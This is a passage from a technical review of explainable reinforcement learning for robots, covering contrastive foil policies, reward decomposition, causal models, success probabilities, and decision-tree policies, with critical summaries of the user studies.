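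Swapping the two terms corrects the sign, but R is still the immediate reward. On most of the grid every step earns the same reward, so the difference is zero and the user's action gets no bonus, even if one direction leads to the goal and the other to the monster. The ratio of discount factors is also a problem. According to the paper, setting γ_f to 0 forces the robot to take the user's action near the starting point, but it also makes the ratio, and therefore the whole reward, zero.

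A bonus that fits the stated aim would use the gap between the learned Q-values:

bonus = w × [Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f)] × (1 + ε)

Suppose the learned action is worth 6 in every state and the user's action is worth 5. With σ = 2 and ε = 1, adding this bonus directly to the Q-value of the user's action gives the following results.

| Distance from the current state | Weight | Bonus | New value of the user's action | Action chosen |
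|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | The user's |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 6.56 | The user's |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 5.74 | The learned one |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 5.04 | The learned one |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 5.00 | The learned one |

The robot follows the foil at distances 0 and 1, then returns to its own policy, so the foil ends well before the weight reaches zero. The foil's length depends on both ε and σ. With ε = 0.1, the robot would choose the learned action at distance 1, leaving little to compare.

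Anyone who implements the paper's method has to fix the reward first, but this doesn't undermine the general idea of turning a question into a policy.

### Comparing the two paths

The robot simulates both policies from its current state. This requires a transition model, which the robot can learn separately if it doesn't already have one. At each step, the simulation moves to the most likely next state. The robot then translates each resulting path into concepts and outcomes, and its explanation consists of those that appear in only one path.

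Suppose the simulations on the grid give these results:

- **Learned policy:** next to the forest, in the forest, at the goal
- **Foil policy:** next to the forest, next to a trap, next to the monster

Subtracting the foil's consequences from those of the learned policy removes "next to the forest", which is true of both, and leaves "in the forest" and "at the goal". The robot can then say that its route goes through the forest but reaches the goal, and that the user's route does neither.

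This answer omits the monster, which is presumably the main reason for avoiding the user's route. The monster appears only in the opposite subtraction, among the consequences unique to the foil. Van der Waa and colleagues also offer the symmetric difference, which keeps the consequences unique to either path. This answer is longer but better for a user who wants to know what is wrong with her suggestion.

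Sets also don't record how often something occurs. If the learned route crossed one forest square and the foil crossed ten, "in the forest" would be in both sets and so would be left out of the answer, even though the difference in number might be decisive.

Using only the most likely path hides risk in a similar way. Suppose a route passes five traps, and the robot has a 10% chance of slipping into each one. The most likely next state is always safe, so the simulated path contains no fall. But the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the robot could instead build a Markov chain of possible paths, which would keep these probabilities, but their explanation templates don't include probabilities.

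A list of consequences also doesn't show how the robot weighed them. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) addresses this for a mobile robot that has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each objective, the robot generates a foil by looking for a policy that does better on that objective by a set amount while keeping the penalties on the others low. It then states the gains and losses, for example that another route would be 5 minutes shorter but would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4, and that it did not consider this worthwhile. In an experiment, these explanations made people significantly better at judging whether the robot's plan was the best one for a given set of preferences. However, because the robot chooses the alternatives, it may leave out the one the user had in mind.

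### What people preferred in the pilot survey

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations for the grid world and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the robot's behaviour. The explanations covered either a single action or a whole policy, and some were contrastive while others listed all the consequences. Participants then said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations that addressed the robot's strategy and gave ample information.

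This is weak evidence for the method. Participants chose what seemed helpful, but nobody checked whether they could predict the robot better afterwards. The only task was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, and van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made explanations of single actions look trivial. The reported results also don't separate contrastive examples from complete ones, so it is unclear whether contrast helped.

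Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) also found that people favored more information. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, they asked 100 people to rate seven ways of explaining a robot's route, including no explanation. People rated their own understanding higher when the robot listed every move than when it listed only the critical ones, although the shorter list took them less time. Ratings also rose when the robot gave a reason for a single move, such as that it led to the shortest route. The researchers predicted that the full contrastive version, which gave reasons only for the critical moves, would increase understanding, but it did not, and their abstract is more positive than this result.

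### When the simulation is wrong

An explanation based on simulated consequences can only be as accurate as the transition model behind it. Foils make this a serious problem because they send the simulation to places the robot's own policy avoids. A robot that learned early to stay away from the monster may have seen little of how the monster moves. Its model could then predict safe passage or certain death, and the explanation the user reads would be worded just as confidently either way.

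Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) discuss this limitation of their own system in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. The system's world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will change, may predict poorly in situations far from those the robot routinely explored in training. Such models also tend to lose information about the environment that the policy doesn't need. Singh and colleagues suggest making the robot explore beyond its policy during training, though this would take extra time and could be unsafe on a physical machine.

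Their system can also reverse the contrastive question. It generates a picture of how the world would have had to look for the robot to choose the user's preferred action, rather than simulating what would follow from that action. A second network, trained on the robot's experience in reverse order, predicts the earlier state from the later one. If the picture shows an object in a different place, the user can move the object, even if she can't retrain the robot.

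In their experiment, 70 people watched videos of a simulated robot that failed to make coffee because something in its surroundings had changed. They had to pick the cause from 16 combinations of an object and an event. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who saw only the video and snapshots, and they took no longer. But the researchers had deliberately overtrained each robot on one fixed layout, so the pictures nearly showed the scene before the change, and participants could find the cause by comparing two images. A robot trained in varied surroundings might not produce such a revealing picture.

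Simulating several policies also takes time, which Van der Waa and colleagues identify as a limitation in large state spaces. They left tests on harder problems for later. Their method also requires the robot to train a new Q_I for every new question before it can compare paths, which could be slow for someone waiting at a workbench.

### Other ways to specify a foil

A language model can write the foil directly, which removes the training step. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a question in ordinary language, identifies the kind of alternative the user means and simulates it. They tested it on a controller for two pumps that supply four connected water tanks. A user can ask what would happen at a particular pump voltage, why the controller doesn't act more cautiously, or why it doesn't use a simple on-off rule.

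For "more cautiously", the system smooths the controller's actions:

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

At each step, the cautious version closes a fraction α of the gap between its voltage and the original policy's. If the original voltage jumps from 2 to 4 and α is 0.3, the cautious version goes to 2.6 and then to 3.02. For an on-off rule, one language model writes the policy as code and another checks whether the code does what the user asked. In the examples, the foil (the behavior the person expected) applies for a fixed period before the learned policy takes over again, so there is no Gaussian fade to tune.

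The best version picked the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. Kim and colleagues generated these questions themselves and did not test the explanations on users. The system also needs a simulator, which is easier to provide for water tanks than for a room with people in it.

A robot that plans its actions explicitly can treat the foil as a constraint. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes a method that adds the user's suggestion to the planning problem, solves it again and compares the two plans. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, an algorithm that instead starts from a given return and finds the smallest change to a policy that would achieve it. This would suit someone who wants to know what the robot would have to do differently to score higher but has no particular action in mind.

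### Are contrastive explanations easier to use?

The argument for contrastive explanations is based largely on how people explain things to each other. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether contrast also helps when describing a policy. Participants saw a 20 × 20 maze and a decision tree, and had to predict what a character called Bob would do at a marked position. A complete tree gave Bob's action at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree gave his action only where it differed from another character Alice's, and otherwise marked it as the same as hers.

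Participants had memorised Alice's policy, which was to move up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and to stay put if something blocked her way. In a check halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% remembered it correctly.

Small trees had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant answered eight questions, which covered both types of explanation in all four combinations of size. The researchers recruited 87 people but excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.

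| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Felt easier | Correct answers (complete, contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86%, 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84%, 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90%, 80% |

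None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Complete trees did better on speed or perceived difficulty whenever they were no longer than the contrastive ones. Even when the contrastive tree was about half the size, it had no significant advantage. (For the comparison of two large trees, the paper's text gives a p-value of 0.0074 and its appendix gives 0.000074. The smaller number fits the reported test statistic, and the result is significant either way.)

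Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the contrast policy in mind may have taken extra effort. In half of the contrastive questions, participants reached a branch that said "same as Alice" and then had to work out what Alice would do. They expect contrast to be more useful when a complete description is too large to understand. They could not test this because their trees were small enough to fit on a screen.

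Their finding is evidence against using contrast to describe whole policies. It is weaker evidence against van der Waa and colleagues' method, which describes consequences and answers a question the user has asked. Participants had memorized Alice's policy a few minutes earlier, whereas a real foil is what a person already expects, so it should take less effort to remember.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) ran a test closer to that situation, though with belief-desire-intention agents rather than learned policies. His system uses the foil to filter the agent's reasons. When asked why it fetched its own staff card to get coffee, the agent gives six reasons. If the question is why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, it gives two, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

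Winikoff analysed 104 responses from participants who were given a contrastive explanation, a full explanation or no explanation for the actions of a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones for both systems (median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a five-point scale). They improved people's ratings of their own understanding in only one of six scenarios. Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two scenarios people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read nothing. The systems were trustworthy in every scenario, so the experiment did not test whether people would withdraw their trust from a faulty one.

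Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others. Winikoff thinks that in one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, the reason was probably a badly chosen foil. The robot explained why it had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. This wouldn't have helped someone who wondered why the robot turned the pancake at that moment. He recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

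The robot's own earlier policy can also serve as the foil, which is useful when learning has changed its behaviour. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to a simulated agent and then judged whether its updated policy was better than the old one. They judged most accurately when they saw demonstrations chosen to highlight the differences between the two policies. People who saw only the situation they had given feedback on were the best judges of whether the agent had improved there, but that view helped them less in judging it elsewhere.

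## What reasons can a robot draw from its rewards, causes and chances of success?

A Q-value adds up a robot's expected future rewards, and most of the information that could serve as a reason is lost in the sum. Several research groups have therefore changed the training so that the robot either keeps the components of the sum or also learns something people can read.

If the robot picks its action by adding up readable parts, an explanation based on those parts is faithful because they produced the action. If engineers instead take the reason from a second model trained beside the policy, that model may be wrong even while the robot works well.

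### Keeping the rewards apart

Engineers often write a reward as a sum of terms, such as credit for a delivery and penalties for delay and collisions. Ordinary training mixes them. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep them separate. Their program learns one value Q_c for each reward type c and picks the action with the highest sum:

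Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), added up over all reward types c

Suppose the arm at the workbench has two reward types, speed and safety, and its Q-values are 6 for handing over and 5 for waiting.

| Action | Speed | Safety | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Wait | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The robot gives up 2 in safety to gain 3 in speed. It could say, "I am handing the part over now because the time saved outweighs the added risk." A person may well disagree with that trade, which she could not see from the totals alone.

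The parts are only useful if they describe the same policy. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture, trains each part separately, as if the robot would always go on to do what is best for that part alone. In a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs, a program trained this way stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its treasure value assumed that it could still fetch the treasure, and its gold value assumed that it could still fetch the gold, while stepping onto the treasure would have ended the run. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the action a* with the highest total in the next state, then using that one action to update every part:

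Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a)]

When the program stores its values in a table, each part provably converges to the correct value for the best policy. The proof does not cover neural networks.

With many reward types, a full list of differences is too long for a person to use. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, plus the fewest disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary. Suppose the arm's designers add four more reward types, and the total difference is still 1.

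| Reward type | Hand over minus wait |
|---|---|
| Speed | +3 |
| Strain on the arm | +1.5 |
| Tidiness | +0.2 |
| Safety | −2 |
| Energy | −1.2 |
| Noise | −0.5 |

The disadvantages add up to 3.7. Speed contributes only 3, but speed and strain together contribute 4.5, so the robot reports those two. It also reports safety and energy, because their combined 3.2 would outweigh speed if strain were not counted. It leaves out tidiness and noise. The robot can then say that handing over is quicker and eases the load on its arm, and that these benefits outweigh the extra risk and energy.

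Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their displays for engineers, and their best results would be useful to an engineer. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the program's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning. The penalty for crashing had little effect, even close to the ground. In *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed people without expertise bar charts of the reward types and maps of what the program attended to. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the study found that reward decomposition contributed to people's understanding.

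The method also works for robots that act on camera images. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), a separate neural network for each reward component scores every pixel of a colour and depth image, and the robot acts at the pixel with the highest total score.

The main weakness is that the reason is only the name of a reward. From "safety" alone, the person cannot tell whether the danger is her hand, a sharp edge or a part that might slip. The reward also has to consist of parts she understands. Kim and colleagues use a language model to split a reward's program code into named components, which saves labour but works only if the code contains distinct terms.

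### Following causes to a goal

A causal model can show what an action changes in the world. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an action influence graph, in which each node is a variable. Each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the program takes a particular action. The paths these arrows form end at the variables that bring reward.

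Their main example is a program that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Supply depots and barracks both affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the program destroys. A person draws the arrows, and during training the program fits an equation to each set of them by regression. If the equation is linear, the one for training troops has the form

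army size = w₀ + w₁ × depots + w₂ × barracks

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the end of the chain. It reports only the first and last variables, so it answers that it built the depot to increase the number of depots and thereby destroy more enemy units and buildings.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, then compares them with the current ones. In the published example, there is one depot now, and there would be three under those conditions. The program answers that a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, then repeats the goal. This answer omits both numbers, although "I have one depot and would want three before building barracks" would be much more informative.

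Madumal and colleagues tested these answers on 120 online participants, divided equally into four groups. One group received the causal answers, and another received a more detailed version of them. A third received statements about which variables an action was likely to increase, and the fourth received no explanations. Participants watched five clips of the program playing, and those with explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know".

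| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal answers did significantly better than both the statements about variables and no explanation. The detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Without the credit for "I don't know", the means correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal answers and 4.2 with no explanation. The gain is moderate, but the test is a good one because half of the clips showed behaviour that participants had to work out by combining several explanations.

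The researchers also expected better understanding to raise trust, but trust did not rise significantly. They suggest that the program may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case people were right not to trust it more.

One weakness of this approach is that someone has to draw the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the arrows from data, but people still have to divide the environment into variables. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a graph for a program that has already been trained. It predicted behaviour well in four standard test domains, and experts found it useful for interpreting the program's strategy, though the study had too few participants for statistical comparisons. Graphs with hundreds of variables remain difficult to learn and draw.

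### Putting a number on success

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, propose explaining a robot's actions with percentages, which are familiar to most people. Each percentage is the robot's probability of completing the task if it takes that action. Their simulated robot arm, which sorts six objects by colour and shape, can say that it grabbed an object because this gave it a 59% chance of sorting them all, compared with 38% for moving left.

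They compare three ways to get the percentage. The memory-based estimate comes from counting. For each action in each state, the robot divides the number of times it took that action in a successful run by the total number of times it took it. The learning-based estimate uses a second table, which the robot updates in the same way as its Q-values:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

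Here φ is 1 if the robot has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. There is no discount factor, so distant successes count in full. The introspection-based estimate needs no extra learning, because it converts the Q-value directly. If R is the total reward for completing the task, then

P = 1 + ½ log₁₀(Q / R), limited to the range from 0 to 1

For robots whose moves sometimes go astray, the formula also multiplies the result by 1 minus the known rate of random moves.

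Cruz and colleagues compared the estimates on a simulated robot that had to cross a set of six rooms to reach a table. The square root of each estimate's mean squared error gives its typical distance from the count.

| Estimate | Extra memory | Typical gap from the count |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-based | Grows with every run | (the standard of comparison) |
| Learning-based | A second table as large as the Q-table | 10 to 13 percentage points |
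| Introspection-based | None | 7 to 10 percentage points |

As a control, Cruz and colleagues added random noise to the count, which produced gaps of 13 to 16 points. The introspection-based estimate therefore looks like the most accurate of the options that need few computing resources, and it needs the fewest. There are two reasons to doubt that it is the most accurate. The count includes every run since training began, including failures from when the robot was still unskilled, so an estimate that differs from the count may be closer to the robot's present chances. Cruz and colleagues also chose the shape of the introspection formula to fit the other two estimates, which accounts for some of the agreement.

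The formula measures distance to the goal. If the goal is n steps away and success is certain, discounting makes the Q-value about R × γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a robot that is certain to succeed in 20 steps reports a 54% chance, and at 44 steps it reports zero. Near the goal, the formula can overestimate the chance of success. If the next move has an even chance of earning the full reward and otherwise earns nothing, the Q-value is half of R and the formula gives 85%. In six rooms these errors can stay small. For the sorting arm, whose task takes at least 18 steps, Cruz and colleagues used only this estimate, so they had no count to check it against.

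People still find the percentages useful. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, showed online participants four robot tasks, including videos of a real Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each explanation gave either a Q-value or a probability of success. They recruited 228 people and analysed responses from 183, after excluding those who had rushed. The 84 participants who knew little about machine learning rated the usefulness of the percentages at 7.56 out of 10 on average, and the Q-values at 1.94. The 22 self-described experts rated them at 8.36 and 7.33.

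This shows, unsurprisingly, that Q-values are a poor way to explain a robot's choices to the public. Participants did not have to predict the robot's behavior or decide whether to rely on it, and they could not tell whether a percentage was correct, so they would presumably have rated a wrong one just as highly.

The robot chooses actions by Q-value, so even an accurate chance of success may not be the reason for its choice. Suppose the arm has a 99% chance of a successful delivery if it waits and a 95% chance if it hands over the part, but handing over is so much quicker that it has the higher Q-value. The arm hands over the part, and its chance of success can't explain why, because waiting was more likely to succeed.

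### Predicting what the future will contain

Rewards and percentages both leave out what the robot expects to happen. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, have designers choose features that people understand, such as the time a vehicle spends in some area or the fuel it uses. For each action, the program predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if it takes the action and then follows its policy. It then calculates the Q-value from these predictions alone:

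Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), …)

F₁, F₂ and so on are the predictions, and C is a learned function that combines them. The simplest C is a weighted sum. Suppose the arm predicts that handing over will deliver the part 20 seconds sooner than waiting, weighted at 0.15 per second, and will keep the gripper near the person's hand for 4 seconds longer, weighted at −0.5 per second. The results are the same +3 for speed and −2 for safety as before, but the arm can now give the person quantities she can picture: "You will have the part 20 seconds sooner, though I will be close to your hand for 4 seconds longer."

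If C is a neural network, it has no fixed weight for each feature, so Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. The program moves in small steps from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one, measuring at each step how strongly each feature affects the result. A feature's share of the preference is its average effect multiplied by the difference between its two predictions. The shares add up to exactly the gap between the two Q-values, so a minimal sufficient explanation can shorten the list here too.

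The programs in their case studies learned to play as well as standard ones, so the readable structure did not reduce performance there. It also helped expose mistakes. In the pole-balancing task, the program correctly pushed left when the cart neared the right edge of the track, and the explanation gave the cart's position as the main reason. When the researchers mirrored the situation, the program pushed left again, towards the nearby left edge, and the explanation now gave the pole's angle as the reason. Such situations were presumably rare in training. Lin and colleagues did not test the method with users, and designers must supply the features before training starts.

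*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes a program that learns a table of expected future visits alongside its Q-values. For each action a in state s, H(s, a) holds the expected number of later visits to each state-action pair, with distant visits counting for less. The program updates H whenever it updates Q, in the same way. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value at every stage of training.

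Yau and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover this information from Q-values afterwards. In their example, two routes each earn a reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 whichever route the program learned it from, so nobody can tell the route from that value. A simulation would show which route the program takes now, but this can differ from what it learned to expect. They trained one blackjack program on a small, fixed set of past hands. Its table showed an exaggerated expectation of going over 21, which explained why it stopped drawing cards so early. Simulated play did not show this.

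The table grows quickly. A simple taxi game with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 combinations of state and action, so its table needs 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million, entries. A neural network can replace the table, but it is no longer guaranteed to match the Q-values exactly.

Experiential explanations are easier to add to an existing design. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward:

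U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The program compares each source's average influence along the robot's route with its average influence along the route the user expected. In the standard example, the user expected the robot to go up, but it went down. The program outputs the explanation, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

The formula takes the maximum separately for each source, as the hybrid reward architecture does. The value for the stairs is therefore the penalty the robot would reach if it headed straight for them, so it is high anywhere near the stairs, even on a route that passes them safely. The robot could accurately report this value as "This route goes close to the stairs", but "I fear falling" would suggest that it expects to fall.

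These sentences worked well in an experiment with 81 people. Participants watched a simulated robot avoid certain coloured shapes, but were not told which ones were dangerous. They then predicted twice whether the robot would go up or down.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the robot's values | 63.2% |
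| None | 55.0% |

Each group had about 20 people, and only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was significant. The sentences named the dangerous shapes, which was most of what participants needed to know.

### Does the reason match the decision?

With reward decomposition and embedded self-predictions, the robot uses the reported quantities to choose its action. The other methods report something the robot learned or calculated separately, so how well the report matches what the robot used to choose its action has to be measured.

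| Source of the reason | Relation to the decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | The robot adds up the reported values | Exact total |
| Embedded self-predictions | The robot calculates Q from the predictions | Exact total |
| Table of expected visits | Learned beside Q | Exact with tables, not guaranteed with networks |
| Action influence graph | Equations fitted beside the policy | Predicts the next action 57% to 95% of the time |
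| Influence predictors | Networks trained beside the policy | Predict the next action 72% of the time |

The accuracy range for the action influence graph covers six test domains, using linear equations. The 95% is from StarCraft II, the game used in the human experiment, so participants saw the method where it predicted best. The equations predicted 68% of the program's actions in Lunar Lander and 57% in a simulated walking robot. If a model gets a third of the actions wrong, its explanations will sometimes give a good reason for something the robot was not going to do.

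The influence predictors agreed with the policy more often in the states that mattered more, those where at least one source of reward had a strong influence. Agreement rose to 83% in these states and exceeded 90% at higher thresholds. Given these figures, a designer could add a simple safeguard by withholding the explanation whenever the second model predicts a different action from the one the robot took.

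The components can add up exactly to the total and still be wrong. If the robot wrongly predicts that the person will have the part 20 seconds sooner, the explanation shows the robot's actual mistake, which makes it the most useful kind of explanation for someone looking for faults.

Most of these methods have run only in games and simulators, though physical tests of related ideas have begun. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a real Franka arm name the parts of its reward that its teacher has left unclear. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) uses a causal model of how competent a robot's driving looks to people. The researchers first used the model only to rate recorded drives, and its ratings agreed with those of human annotators. When the controller then consulted the model while driving, the robot navigated better than with the standard software. A reason drawn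 from the model would then describe something that affected the robot's motion, but the study did not test explanations on anyone.

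## Can a person read or preview the policy itself?

Designers can also show people a robot's policy directly instead of generating sentences about it. If the policy is a short series of tests, a person can read it. If it is a neural network with a million parameters, which she can't read, she can watch clips of what the robot does at the moments that matter most.

### A policy in the form of a tree

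A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A small one for the arm at the workbench might look like this:

- Is the person's hand open?
  - No: wait.
  - Yes: is the part heavier than 2 kg?
    - No: hand it over.
    - Yes: is her hand within 30 cm?
      - Yes: hand it over.
      - No: wait.

The tree has three tests and four endings, called leaves, for a total of seven nodes. To predict what the arm will do, she starts at the top and follows the branch for each answer until she reaches a leaf. She can also see what the arm ignores. No test mentions her other hand, so she knows that picking up a screwdriver with it will not stop the arm.

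The tree is a perfectly faithful explanation if it controls the robot, because following it produces the action. But if it only describes a network that controls the robot, it can be as wrong as the linear copy in Oh's pole-balancing demonstration.

Good small decision trees are hard to find. *SPOT* (2025) explains that the number of possible trees grows combinatorially with depth, so trying them all works only in very small cases. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, relies on many tiny improvements, but a tiny adjustment to a tree's yes-or-no test usually changes nothing and occasionally reverses the answer.

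### Copying a trained network

One solution is to train a network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
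3. Draw a sample from the data that favours states where a mistake would be costly, and fit a tree to it.
4. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never reach, and the tree needs examples of how to recover from them. An older method, DAGGER, also does this but gives every state equal weight. VIPER weights each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values. If the gap is 2 in one state and 14 in another, the second is seven times as likely to be drawn, so more of the tree's limited number of tests go to states where the choice of action matters most.

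In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Anyone can read the pole-balancing tree, which is a single test with two possible actions. The half-cheetah tree earns 96% of the network's reward but is too large for anyone to read. The last bit of performance can also require a much larger tree. In Pong, 127 nodes were enough for 20 points, and the 21st point took another 642. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

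Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. Their tree for simplified Pong had played perfectly in tests, but when they tried to prove that it never loses, they found a case in which it could. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. They added one test at the top of the tree and then proved that the repaired tree never loses. A person who can read the tree can make this kind of repair by hand, which is not possible with a network.

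### Training a soft tree and making it crisp

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, train the tree itself by gradient descent. To make this possible, they replace each yes-or-no test with a soft one that sends part of the decision down each branch:

share sent to "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − φ)))

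The x's are features of the state, the β's are their weights, φ is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the share changes near the threshold. Small adjustments now have small effects, so gradient descent works. But a soft tree is hard to read, because every test mixes several features and every leaf contributes to the action.

After training, Silva and colleagues make the tree crisp. Each test keeps only the feature with the largest weight, and each leaf keeps only its preferred action. Suppose the arm has a soft test that combines how open the person's hand is with how still it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

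0.6 × openness + 0.4 × stillness > 0.5

The crisp version drops stillness and divides the threshold by 0.6, which leaves "openness > 0.83". If her hand is fairly open (0.7) and very still (0.9), the weighted sum is 0.78. With α = 10, the soft test gives handing over 94% of the weight. Under the crisp test, the arm waits because 0.7 is below 0.83.

Errors like this can ruin a policy, as the average rewards in four tasks show.

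| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Crisp tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| A StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

Silva and colleagues report that their approach equals or outperforms a network in every task. This is true of the soft trees but not of the crisp trees, which are the ones people can read. In Lunar Lander, the crisp tree lost all the improvement that training had made over a mediocre policy. The crisp tree still did much better than the network in the wildfire task.

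The researchers also asked 15 people to work out a policy's action in five states. People were faster with a crisp decision tree or a list of rules than with a neural network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable.

### Making each test an action

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues change the problem the robot learns to solve and keep the learning algorithm mostly the same. The robot starts each decision with only a range for each feature, such as 0–5 kg for a part's weight. Besides its normal actions, it can check whether a feature is above some value. If it checks whether the part is heavier than 2 kg and the answer is yes, the range narrows to 2–5 kg. Each check carries a small penalty. Once the robot takes a normal action, the ranges reset.

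The policy may use only these ranges, never the exact values. Any policy limited this way is equivalent to a tree, even if a neural network computes it. A program builds the tree by first giving the network the starting ranges. If the network outputs a question, the program adds a test to the tree and follows both answers. If the network outputs a normal action, the program adds a leaf. The finished tree matches the learned policy exactly.

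During training, a second value function sees the exact state and helps to estimate future rewards. It has no part in the final policy.

The penalty for questions also discourages unnecessary ones. In a task about making an item from prerequisites, this method's trees got about the same reward as VIPER's but were roughly 4 levels deep instead of 6. The method has a bigger advantage when the tree must be shallow. In another task, a vehicle travels 50 units along a road, either in a safe lane that gives 10% less reward or in two lanes with potholes. An expert without a depth limit learns to weave between the potholes, and a shallow tree copies this badly. A program that learns under the depth limit can use the safe lane more, and it got more reward than VIPER's trees of the same depth.

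### How well do trees control robots now?

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) cites 2024 work by Vos and Verwer as showing that tree policies can perform as well as neural networks, so performance is no longer always an obstacle to using them. The paper adds two displays for a tree that balances a pole on a cart. One highlights the path through the tree as each decision happens, and the other maps the action for every combination of the pole's angle and speed. The map assumes that the cart is stationary at the centre of the track, so it shows only part of the policy.

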